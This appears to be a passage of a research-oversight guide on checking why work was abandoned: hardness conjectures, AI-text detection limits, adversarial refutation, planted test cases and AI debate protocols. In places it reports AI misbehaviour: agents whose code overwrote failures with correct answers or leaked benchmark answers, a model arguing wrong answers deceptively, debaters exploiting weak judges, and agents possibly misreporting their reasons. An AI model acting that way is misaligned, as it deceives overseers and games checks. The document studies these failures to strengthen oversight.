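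If an assumption implies a result, the result is at least as probable as the assumption. An overseer who gave SETH a probability of 0.9 therefore had to give the attention bounds at least 0.9. Somebody has now refuted SETH by a route other than fast attention, so the attention team has lost that minimum. The bounds could still be true, because the proofs showed only that fast attention would refute SETH.

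The overseer should next check whether a weaker assumption would be enough for the proofs. In this case, the orthogonal vectors conjecture is such an assumption. Under it, no algorithm solves the orthogonal vectors problem in *N*^(2 − ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero, once the length of the vectors is a large enough multiple of log *N*. Huang and Chen point out that Alman and Song's proof goes through orthogonal vectors and holds directly under this conjecture, so the refutation of SETH does not affect it. The proof by Duman Keles and colleagues also starts from orthogonal vectors. Both theorems mention only SETH, so someone who read only the theorems would miss this.

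The conjecture is still open. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, writes that nobody knows how to turn the new SAT algorithms into a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors, because the known reductions go only one way. The obvious way to write an orthogonal vectors problem as a formula with short clauses needs at least about *N* variables. With that many variables, even the new algorithms would take far longer than comparing every pair, which takes *N*² steps.

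The refutation does give faster algorithms for some problems. Those that can be translated into SAT without adding many variables, such as finding the largest set of unconnected points in a network, now have subexponential algorithms. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes others that do not seem to benefit, mostly because their solutions have to form a connected network. A natural way to express connectedness uses about *n* log *n* variables, which makes the exponent in the new running time larger than *n*. An overseer who reads that a hardness assumption has been refuted therefore needs to know whether the team's problem can be translated into SAT with few extra variables, because the translation that supported the bound ran from SAT to the team's problem and does not carry the new algorithm over.

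Many older results also survive in a slightly weaker form. MIT Hardness Group and colleagues return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. The new algorithms do not contradict it. Its modern form rules out algorithms that solve SAT in 2^(*n*^(1 − ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. For certain route-planning problems on planar maps, ETH had ruled out algorithms whose running times have exponents that grow more slowly than √*n*. The older hypothesis rules out exponents of *n*^(1/2 − ε), which is almost as strong. If a team stopped because such a problem was out of reach at its scale, the refutation of ETH gives the team little reason to start again.

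The new algorithms also haven't made large SAT problems practical. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would fall to half of *n* only when *n* reached 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. According to a news report by Voss (2026), *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than exhaustive search only above 10^10,000 variables.

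The refutation also illustrates that an overseer may learn little from a Lean check about why a theorem is true. OpenAI had checked its result in Lean, but Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed ETH with Ramamohan Paturi, found the first version completely unreadable, according to 许's Chinese-language article *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026). Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT worked on the result, and the group prepared a clearer version before its release. An overseer who wants to know which premise to question, or whether a weaker premise would be enough, needs a proof that people can follow.

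### Refuted hypotheses and unchanged costs

Two other assumptions proved false in the same month, and in these cases the problems did become easier. 3SUM asks whether three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook methods take about *n*³ steps. Researchers had assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered.

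A team that stopped because "nobody can solve 3SUM in less than quadratic time" gave a reason that is now false. If it stopped because the computation would take too long, little has changed. The new exponent reduces the number of steps by a factor of *n*^0.0008, which is 1.017 when *n* is a billion, so the new method would take 1.6 percent less time if each step took equally long. The factor reaches 2 only at *n* = 2^1,250, a number with 377 digits. For shortest paths in a network of a million points, the saving is 0.7 percent. In practice the textbook methods are probably still faster, because the new algorithm is more complicated.

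Exponents sometimes fall further after a first breakthrough, and Chukhin mentions faster 3SUM algorithms that followed within weeks. The overseer should therefore ask how large a speedup would make the work worthwhile. If the team needs a tenfold speedup on a billion numbers, the exponent has to drop to about 1.89. The team can then compare later papers with that figure.

These refutations also affect how much to trust the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The evidence for the 3SUM and shortest paths conjectures had been decades of failed attempts to find faster algorithms, along with proofs that none existed within certain restricted models of computation. For example, any method that finds shortest paths only by comparing path lengths needs about *n*³ steps. That theorem is still true, but the new algorithm avoids the limit by removing the lengths and then counting triangles in a network with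 fast matrix multiplication, which the restricted model does not allow.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Claude's method used an identity that Schönhage published in 1981. The earlier failures were sound evidence against the identities they had tried but poor evidence against the whole approach, and an outsider would have found it hard to see the difference.

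The orthogonal vectors conjecture rests on the same kinds of evidence. Chukhin proves a version of it for circuits with a fixed number of layers, as long as the vectors are somewhat longer than the conjecture requires. The proof covers only this restricted kind of computation, and a future algorithm may fall outside it. In its favour, the conjecture has survived the attacks that defeated related conjectures. Of the seven famous problems that Alman and Vassilevska Williams list at the start of their paper, their method speeds up all except orthogonal vectors and a general form of SAT. An overseer can still reasonably think the conjecture is more likely true than false, though with less confidence than most experts had in SETH a year ago.

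### Two theorems about detecting AI-written text

A theorem can be true, need no unproved assumption, and still not support the conclusion people draw from it. In 2023 many people wanted software that could tell whether a person or a language model had written a text. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on every such detector.

The limit depends on the total variation distance between human and AI texts, here called *V*. *V* is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a model's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector marks some set of texts as AI-written, so the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most *V*.

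Sadasivan and colleagues express this as a bound on the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The bound is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + *V* − *V*²/2.

If *V* is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595. At that value, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts would catch at most 11 percent of AI texts. They also argued that *V* shrinks as models get better at imitating people, and showed that paraphrasing AI texts made existing detectors much less accurate.

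Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but questioned a premise. It applies to a single text. A detector may have many texts from one source, such as the posts of one social media account. The same formula then applies to the whole collection, with the distance *V*ₙ between collections of *n* texts in place of *V*. If the texts are independent, *V*ₙ approaches 1 as *n* grows, whenever *V* is above zero. A standard inequality gives

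*V*ₙ ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−*nV*²/2).

With *V* = 0.1 and 1,000 texts, the exponent is −5 and *V*ₙ is at least 0.987. The best possible detector then has an AUROC of at least (1 + *V*ₙ)/2, or 0.993.

Often fewer texts are enough. Suppose the only difference is that a certain phrase appears in 55 percent of AI texts and 45 percent of human ones, so *V* is again 0.1. A detector that counts the texts containing the phrase needs about 270 texts to keep both kinds of error at 5 percent. The number grows in proportion to 1/*V*², so if *V* fell to 0.01, the detector would need about 27,000.

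The premise to check here is that the texts are independent. One human writer may use the phrase out of habit in most of their texts. If the correlation between any two texts by the same person is 0.05, 270 of them carry about as much information as 270 / (1 + 269 × 0.05), or 19, independent texts. Even an unlimited number would carry no more information than 20 independent texts. Chakraborty and colleagues also analyze dependent texts and find that the detector needs more of them. Their theorem also assumes that one source wrote the whole collection, which is false if a student writes some essays and generates others. And it applies to the best possible detector, which requires knowing how both kinds of text are distributed. Nobody knows this, so the theorem doesn't show how to build one.

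The two theorems are consistent, and neither settles whether a detector will work today, because that depends on *V*. A detector's measured error rates give a minimum value for *V*. If it catches 95 percent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones, *V* is at least 0.94 for the texts in the test, and the 2023 bound allows an AUROC of up to 0.998. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector tested had error rates close to zero on medium and long passages. *V* was therefore large for those passages, and the 2023 bound did not rule out accurate detection. *V* may differ for texts that somebody has rewritten to avoid detection, very short texts, and texts from newer models.

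Developers can also make *V* larger on purpose by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that anyone with the key can look for. With a watermark, the premise that the model imitates people as closely as it can no longer holds. However, watermarking depends on the developer's cooperation, and paraphrasing can weaken the pattern. A team that stopped work on detectors in 2023 because of the theorem also assumed that *V* was small and would stay small for the texts it cared about. The team could have tested that assumption with data.

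### What to conclude from a no-go theorem

In physics, a no-go theorem is a proof that some goal is impossible to achieve. The philosopher Radin Dardashti (2021), in *No-go Theorems: What Are They Good For?*, argues that scientists have often drawn the wrong lesson from these theorems. Such a theorem shows only that a goal conflicts with a set of assumptions, so researchers might reject an assumption instead of the goal. Some of the assumptions are about the world, while others come with the mathematical framework, and researchers may not notice they are making them. On this view, a no-go theorem is most useful for identifying assumptions to question.

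Supersymmetry is a well-known example. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under their assumptions, the symmetries of space and time cannot combine with the internal symmetries of particles in any interesting way. One assumption was that all symmetries belong to a Lie algebra, a standard mathematical structure. In the 1970s physicists allowed a broader structure and obtained supersymmetry, which links the two basic classes of particles, fermions and bosons. The theorem was correct, and its assumptions helped them find the new symmetry.

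For the attention and text-detection theorems, the useful next step was to list the premises, and several turned out to be easy to drop. An impossibility argument can still justify stopping. Every theorem has premises, so a team could continue any line of research forever by saying that one of them might be dropped. A team that wants to continue should name the premise and say what becomes possible without it. For attention with a fixed dimension of 64, the gain was a factor of about 2.3 at best, which few teams would pursue.

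Even a successful way around an impossibility argument can take up a lot of researchers' time. Supersymmetry, which gets around Coleman and Mandula's theorem, occupied thousands of physicists for decades, and the Large Hadron Collider has found none of the particles the theory predicts. A laboratory that read the theorem in 1967 and moved on to other work would not obviously have made a mistake.

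A conditional result can also justify stopping, even though it doesn't prove the goal impossible. If the attention team found a subquadratic algorithm in Alman and Song's setting, it would also have solved the orthogonal vectors problem faster than anyone before. A group of four engineers with three months is unlikely to do that. This argument holds even if the conjecture is false, as long as it is hard to refute. The argument has been somewhat weaker since October 2026, because AI models overturned several assumptions of this kind within weeks, after human researchers had failed for decades. For a team with access to such a model, an attempt may take little enough effort to be worth making.

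The record should then give difficulty, rather than impossibility, as the reason for stopping, and list the premises that would change the decision. The attention team could write that it stopped because success in the general case would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture, and that it has not tested whether its own model falls under the general case. Huang and Chen note that attention becomes a low-dimensional problem when the matrix of queries or keys has low rank, meaning that a few directions account for all its variation. If someone later measured a rank of three or less in the model, Huang and Chen's almost linear algorithm would apply whether or not the conjecture is true.

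## Giving an opponent the task of refuting the claim

Once the attention team has decided to stop, it has little reason to measure the rank of its own matrices. An overseer can give that work to an opponent (a person or AI system) whose task is to find a method that succeeds where the team says none can. One working method would refute the claim, and the overseer can check it directly.

A team's review of its own work is a poor substitute for an opponent's attempt to refute it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, that took its main thesis from a source paper and then had to name the weakest point in its conclusion. The agent questioned a causal link later in the argument but never the thesis, and its work still got full marks.

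### How the procedure works

The overseer and the team first store the claim's full wording with the data and the scoring script, and agree that neither side may change any of it later. Otherwise the team could narrow the claim after a counterexample, and the opponent could win by solving an easier task.

*From Prose to Properties* presents a tool that turns claims into small programs. Each program fixes the quantities to compare, the cases the claim covers and the rule for deciding whether it holds, before the tool reads any data. For example, a paper on image classifiers claims that one measure predicts accuracy on new data better than another does on four named data sets. The result reverses on a fifth data set, which the claim excludes. A program that includes the claim's scope treats the fifth data set as a boundary, but without the scope it would report a refutation. Many claims don't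 fit this format, and the researchers managed to write only 54 of 243 existing claims as programs and link them fully to evidence.

Next, the overseer appoints an opponent with no stake in the decision and rewards it for finding a counterexample. For a claim about a family, the counterexample is a member that reaches the threshold within the budget. For a narrow claim such as "this recipe fails", it can be a corrected version of the team's own code. If the overseer rewarded objections instead, the opponent could earn the reward by listing many possible weaknesses, which every study has.

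The opponent gets the code, the logs and a budget. The logs show where the team stopped searching, which is often the best place to start. The budget has to be fixed and recorded because a failure to refute the claim is weak evidence for it unless the overseer knows how hard the opponent tried.

A good opponent often looks for the smallest case that could refute the claim. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes researchers giving a model a paper on allocating items that arrive one at a time and asking it to solve any open question in it. The model picked a conjecture from 2015 and refuted it with three items and two recipients, after checking all six orders in which the items could arrive. Proving the conjecture would have raised the guaranteed performance of a simple allocation rule from 0.5 to 0.567 of the optimum. The counterexample means that the 0.567 guarantee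 can't be proved through this conjecture, but the rule might still achieve it.

The original researcher then gets to answer, and may object that the counterexample used test data, went over the budget or came from outside the family. If the two sides still disagree, they should look for an experiment whose outcome they predict differently. It also helps to confirm that a run matches the conditions stated in the claim before counting its result as evidence, as the automated, code-executing reviewer described in *FactReview* (2026) does.

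A third party can check objections that concern a citation or a step in an argument. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), an AI referee raises objections to a mathematical conjecture, and an agent from a different model family checks each serious one with a budget of $2 and 40 steps. The agent must open any source the objection cites and verify any counterexample. It can then conclude that the objection stands, is less severe than stated, is mistaken, or could not be assessed. Without the last option, the agent would have to guess when it ran out of budget.

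In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), OpenAI's Codex tries to refute results in economic theory. A result is kept only if Codex fails and a person confirms that Codex did not overlook anything. In the worked example, Codex found a counterexample to a claim that was supposed to hold in every outcome, and the researchers weakened it to a claim about the average.

If an objection holds up, the claim has to change. In the TabPFN run, a sound objection led only to caveats. The overseer can prevent this by making the decision to stop depend on the claim's frozen wording, which the team must either defend or replace. If the checking software turns out to be faulty, its earlier verdicts also need to be rechecked. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a case in which agents repaired a checking pipeline that had accepted bad steps, replayed every record through it and withdrew the claim they had based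 on it. They kept the old records so that others could trace the change.

### Planting lines that are known to work

An opponent that finds nothing may have missed the mistake. An overseer can measure how often this happens by planting cases, which are lines of research known to work but presented as failures. To make one, somebody introduces a fault that makes a working method fail, then writes an ordinary report with a reason for stopping. The overseer mixes these reports with real ones and gives the opponent the same budget for each. The opponent's catch rate is the share of planted cases for which it produces a working version.

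Real mistakes make good planted cases. Kimi K3's first version of SOAP would suit because the bug was subtle, the repair is known and the repaired code did far better. Other cases could use a learning rate that is ten times too low, or runs that end before the learning rate drops. Some should contain no bug. For example, a report could describe six sound experiments on weak members of a family and conclude that no member works, when a seventh does. That resembles the TabPFN case, and an opponent that only inspects code would miss the error.

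The mix also needs lines of research that really do fail, so that the overseer can measure how often the opponent "refutes" a true claim. As when calibrating a replicator, the overseer should prefer methods that the opponent cannot have read about, because a model that recognises a famous optimizer can conclude from memory that it works.

Programs can be very good at finding simple planted faults. *From Prose to Properties* altered numbers in published tables so that they contradicted the papers' claims. Its tool caught all 553 faults and raised no false alarms on 19 valid tables. A language model that read the same evidence caught 342, and one with a calculator caught 319. But these faults contradicted a claim already turned into a program, and no such program can detect a method that nobody has tried.

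In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) came closer to what an overseer needs by planting flaws in the design of experiments. They changed about 2 percent of the text of experiments from published machine learning papers to introduce one flaw in each. One type of flaw, which they call a blocked mechanism, removes the situation in which the method would be useful. A team that ran such an experiment would probably find nothing and might drop a method that works.

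The models saw each pair of designs, one sound and one flawed, side by side in both orders and had to pick the sound one. The best models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, were right in both orders for 78 to 79 percent of 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25 percent. Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 percent of individual comparisons, but in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs. Models often preferred the flawed design because it looked more specific, more open about its weaknesses or more conventional.

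These rates probably understate how well models detect ordinary flaws, because the researchers removed pairs that several models found easy, and human checkers estimated that only 86 percent of the pairs were valid. But an opponent in a real dispute has no sound design to compare the flawed one with.

As with a replicator, a handful of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of an opponent's catch rate. Suppose the overseer gave an abandoned line a 30 percent chance of working before the opponent tried to refute the reason for stopping. If the opponent caught 8 of 10 planted cases and fails to refute the reason, that chance falls to between 1 and 19 percent, based on the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate. If it caught 24 of 30, the range is 3 to 14 percent.

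The catch rate also applies only to faults like the planted ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a test in which one model knowingly argued for wrong answers to difficult science questions while a smaller model questioned it. The smaller model accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers when the first model simply argued its case, and 18 of 198 when the first model followed a deceptive strategy. According to the paper, these rates cover only the two ways of deceiving that the researchers tried, and another strategy might succeed far more often.

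### Why the opponent should run the code

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) provides evidence on how AI referees do this work. Maier (2026) describes its results in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies with code and data, and reviewed each other's work. Most studies involved language models small enough for other agents to rerun the experiments.

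Many of the agents' studies had null results, and the agents reasoned worst about these. Of 552 abstracts that reported a non-significant result, 68 percent treated it as proof of no effect. Agents also mistook faults in their equipment for findings. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors from a service that was rejecting their requests and described the plot as a "collapse" of self-improvement. An opponent can quickly check for both mistakes by calculating the largest effect the data allow and reading the raw output of a few failed runs.

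One laboratory founded a journal with AI referees, some of which read only the text of a submission. These referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly described the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

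The referees' objections were therefore almost no help in judging whether a draft was broken. If half of all drafts are broken, an objection from a referee with these rates raises the probability that a draft is broken from 50 to 52 percent (11/21), and the lack of one lowers it to 45 percent (5/11). Sixteen pairs are too few to estimate the rates precisely. Still, an overseer who relied on such a referee would penalise a team for stating the limits of its negative result, which a team should do.

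Referees' criticisms became much more useful once somebody tested them. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms rated as major, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 rated as minor. An overseer who accepted every major criticism untested would have been wrong about half the time. Ignoring the minor ones would have meant missing 24 conclusions that did not hold. The scripts can contain errors too, so the original researcher should see them before the overseer acts on the result.

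Reading the code can also expose faults. When a credit outage stopped the referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found within 15 minutes that none of them did what its paper claimed. In one, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then checked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and retracted it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from the reported 91.7 percent to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant. These faults made methods look better than they were, but an opponent would read the code for faults that hide a success.

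*Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) found the same pattern in physics. An AI agent tried to reproduce 111 papers that rely on computer calculations and made 88 substantive criticisms, 85 of them only after running a calculation. By reading alone, it found two real errors, one of them an energy at least a thousand times too large to be physically possible.

Adding opponents helps less if they run on the same model. About two-thirds of the agents in Ahmad and Schmidgall's study used Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, relays a similar experience from a protein design competition, where a separate reviewing agent helped one team but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. Running code reduces this problem because a script's output doesn't depend on the model's assumptions,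 but the model still chooses which script to write. If every model in a family assumes that a kind of method is hopeless, none will test it. At least one opponent should therefore come from another model family or be a human expert.

### How questions can verify a universal claim

An opponent's failure to find a refutation, even after a long search, does not prove that none exists. But for some claims about every possible case, a verifier can become almost certain by asking an untrusted prover a few random questions. The sum-check protocol, which computer scientists devised in 1990, shows how this method works and why it is rarely available for research claims.

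Take the claim that no choice of true or false for *x*₁ and *x*₂ satisfies "*x*₁ and *x*₂ and not *x*₁". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "and" becomes multiplication and "not *x*₁" becomes 1 − *x*₁, which gives the polynomial

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ · *x*₂ · (1 − *x*₁).

It equals 1 for a setting that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other, so its sum over all four settings is the number of settings that work. Claiming that none works therefore means claiming that the sum is zero. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* explains how the same idea lets a verifier check the number of solutions of any such formula. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 101, so −20 and 81 count as the same number.

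In round 1, the prover leaves *x*₁ open as *X*, adds up over *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, and sends the result:

*s*₁(*X*) = 0 + *X*(1 − *X*) = *X* − *X*².

The verifier calculates *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = 0 + 0 = 0, which matches the claim. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates *s*₁(5) = 5 − 25 = −20.

In round 2, the prover has to justify that −20. It sets *x*₁ to 5, leaves *x*₂ open and sends

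*s*₂(*X*) = 5 · *X* · (1 − 5) = −20*X*.

The verifier calculates *s*₂(0) + *s*₂(1) = 0 − 20 = −20, as required. It picks another random number, say 7, and gets *s*₂(7) = −140. Finally, it evaluates the original polynomial for itself at the two random numbers and gets *g*(5, 7) = 5 · 7 · (−4) = −140. The values agree, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the formula is "*x*₁ and *x*₂", which one setting satisfies, and the prover still claims that none does. The true first message would be *s*₁(*X*) = *X*, but the verifier would reject it at once because 0 + 1 = 1, not the claimed 0. The prover therefore has to send something else, such as the constant 0. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false message almost certainly disagrees with the true one at the verifier's random number. If that number is 5, the prover has to defend the value 0 when the true value is 5,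 which forces it to send another false message in round 2. If it sends 0 again and the second random number is 7, the verifier calculates 5 · 7 = 35 and rejects because this isn't 0.

The lie succeeds only if the verifier picks a number where a false message gives the same value as the true one. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, limits this probability in general to the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable, divided by the prime. The limit here is 2/101. For the first formula, with degrees 2 and 1, it is 3/101, and a larger prime makes it negligible. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. The prover may still have to do an enormous calculation.

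The protocol works because a single working setting changes the polynomial almost everywhere, including at values such as *x*₁ = 5 that represent neither true nor false. Most research claims have no such property. If a seventh TabPFN signal would detect lost accuracy, questions about the first six cannot reveal this, because their scores contain no evidence of it.

*The Sum-Check Protocol* describes a last step in which the verifier also has to evaluate the original polynomial itself. To do this, an overseer would need an exact formula for whether each method succeeds, and the formula would also have to give meaningful values between methods. In neural network training, finding out whether a method succeeds requires running it, and the result is noisy. A team that can write its problem as a logical formula has such a polynomial, but it may find it easier to supply a proof that a program can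 check.

### Debates about long arguments

AI debate extends the use of an opponent to claims that can't be expressed as a formula. Two AI systems argue about a claim. One attacks a step in the other's argument, and they then argue about that step until they reach a question that a human judge can settle without examining the whole argument.

In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a serious difficulty with this plan, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. In debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could find. Suppose a team divides a family of methods into 100 cases and argues that each case fails, but one of the arguments is wrong. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false without knowing where the mistake is. If it can show the judge five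 randomly chosen cases, it has a 5 percent chance of including the flawed one. An honest team with 100 correct arguments would look almost the same to the judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the opponent estimate probabilities instead of requiring them to find a flaw. The prover, Alice, divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the argument contains a flaw that neither of them can locate, Alice cannot reliably tell where Bob's probabilities are wrong, so she gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

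In the example, Bob could give each of the 100 cases a probability of 99 percent and the whole claim a probability of zero. These numbers are consistent if exactly one case is wrong and Bob has no idea which. But Bob could give the same numbers if all 100 cases were right, and Alice could then show only that each probability was off by one percentage point. To win, Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument that depends on all 100 cases being right is not stable, so Alice loses with it even when it is correct.

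Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error. They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with about as much computation as the prover uses, while an honest prover can win only with a stable argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that three of the authors found and corrected. When a claim of infeasibility loses such a debate, the overseer should treat it as unproved rather than refuted.

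*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the requirement a rule of the debate. In its example, a research agent, Alice, defends a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so Alice must have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks a paper at random from the supposed two-thirds and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a misreported one. Eleven such checks give about a 96 percent chance of catching the lie.

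If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper would reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. A claim that 100 separate cases all fail is even more sensitive, since one mistake would overturn it, and Bob would have to check 95 cases for a 95 percent chance of finding that mistake. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only for verdicts. A team that wants its infeasibility claim to survive such a debate therefore needs an argument that holds despite some errors, such as one that identifies a shared cause of failure supported by many independent tests.

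These are theorems about idealised debaters, and experiments have given mixed results. None of the experiments tested reasons for abandoning research, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Debate helped AI judges in some settings and not in others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

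Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic improved the judge's verdicts on programming and logic tasks in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised its objections. These two conditions plausibly explain when a critic helps, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. An overseer can test for both conditions on planted cases before relying on an opponent.

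They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of reply made no measurable difference. But their judges had to decide whether a fixed answer to a well-defined problem was right. In a dispute over a negative result, one reply from the original researcher is still worth having, because the researcher may know that the opponent's example lies outside the claim or used the test data. After that reply, a run is probably more useful than further argument.

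### What it means if nobody refutes the claim

If the opponent's method reaches the threshold on fresh data within the frozen terms, the claim is false, even if the opponent was lucky or wanted the line of research to continue. If the opponent fails, the overseer has to consider the opponent's skill, budget and incentives when interpreting the result.

The catch rate measures the opponent's skill. If an opponent that catches 80 percent of planted cases fails to refute the claim, the chance that the line would have worked falls from 30 percent to about 8 percent. With an opponent that catches only 20 percent, it falls to about 26 percent. The calculation is the same as for a failed test with that power, and it assumes that any real mistake is about as hard to find as the planted ones.

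The opponent's chance of refuting the claim on a given budget depends on how many methods in the family would work. In the earlier example, a team tried twenty methods from a family of 1,024. Suppose the opponent tests 50 of the remaining 1,004, chosen at random. If ten of the 1,004 work, the opponent has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one works, the chance is 5 percent, and the overseer learns almost nothing from a failure. An opponent that understands why the first twenty failed can choose better than at random. The overseer can use the planted cases to check whether it does, provided that some of them include a single working method in a large family.

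An opponent may also fail to refute a claim because trying was not worth the money. Suppose a refutation earns a contractor $2,000 and an attempt costs $300 in time and computing. The contractor loses money on average unless the chance of success is above 15 percent. A contractor who estimates the chance at 5 percent will do as little as possible, and a report of finding nothing will reflect that estimate more than any search. If one claim in five is a planted false claim and the contractor catches 80 percent of those, the average chance of success rises to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20 percent. An attempt then earns $400 on average, more than the $300 it costs. The contractor has to attempt every claim because it can't tell in advance which ones are planted.

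An AI agent may give up early without any such calculation, as many did in the *RECLAIM* replication study, so the overseer should record both the opponent's budget and how much of it the opponent used. An opponent rewarded for counterexamples may also produce one that exploits the scoring script, so the overseer should keep some data back and do the final run. Carro and colleagues cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit that judge. They also cite evidence that training with debate can reduce reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, which is the subject of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

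The record of an unsuccessful attempt to refute a claim should contain enough detail for a later reader to judge how strong the evidence is. An entry might state that an agent from a different model family, which had caught 24 of 30 planted cases, spent $450 of a $500 budget testing 38 variants and found none that reached the threshold. If the entry said only that "an independent review found no problems", the reader couldn't tell whether the agent had done all this or just read the abstract.

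## Finding out whether the stated reason drove the decision

A claim can hold up against a skilled, well-funded opponent and still have played no part in the decision to stop. The attention team's theorem might be correct, but the team might have stopped because a manager moved two of its four engineers to another project. A factor drove the decision if the decision would have been different without it. In this example, that factor is the loss of the engineers, because the team would have stopped even without the theorem.

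### How a reason and a decision can come apart

A false reason, such as Lilly's 5 percent ceiling, may still have driven the decision if the people who gave it believed it. Correcting a false reason restarts a line of research only if the team was relying on that reason.

The stated reason for stopping may be true but have had no effect on the decision. For example, a team can correctly report that its method failed on three data sets, even though it had decided to stop a week earlier, when its computing grant ran out. It would have stopped however many times the method failed.

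A true reason may also be only one of several. A team might drop a method because it brought little gain, its licence was expensive, and the engineer who understood it had left. If the team mentions only the small gain, it has told the truth, but an overseer would need to know the other reasons to predict whether the team would have kept the method had the gain been larger.

Some drivers are common enough that an overseer can look for them in the records.

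| Possible real driver | What the records might show |
|---|---|
| Budget | The stop follows a spending warning |
| Deadline | Lines opened late get fewer attempts than lines opened early |
| Reward for a finished report | The researcher drafts the conclusion before the deciding experiment |
| Loss of earlier instructions | The stop breaks a rule that an agent received early and no longer has in its working text |
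| Commercial priorities | Several unrelated lines stop soon after a change of strategy |
| A preferred rival idea | Staff or computing moved to the rival before the stop |

An AI system might also misreport its reasons deliberately. The drivers in the table can affect a decision without any intent to deceive, and people often don't hide them. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* reports that, among discontinued trials in mainland China, 40.4 percent of those that had not enrolled anyone stopped for commercial or strategic reasons, compared with 19.1 percent of those that had.

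The records can also rule out a possible cause. The two Opus 4.8 agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and left more than half of their API budget unspent, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain why they gave up.

### How well people explain their own choices

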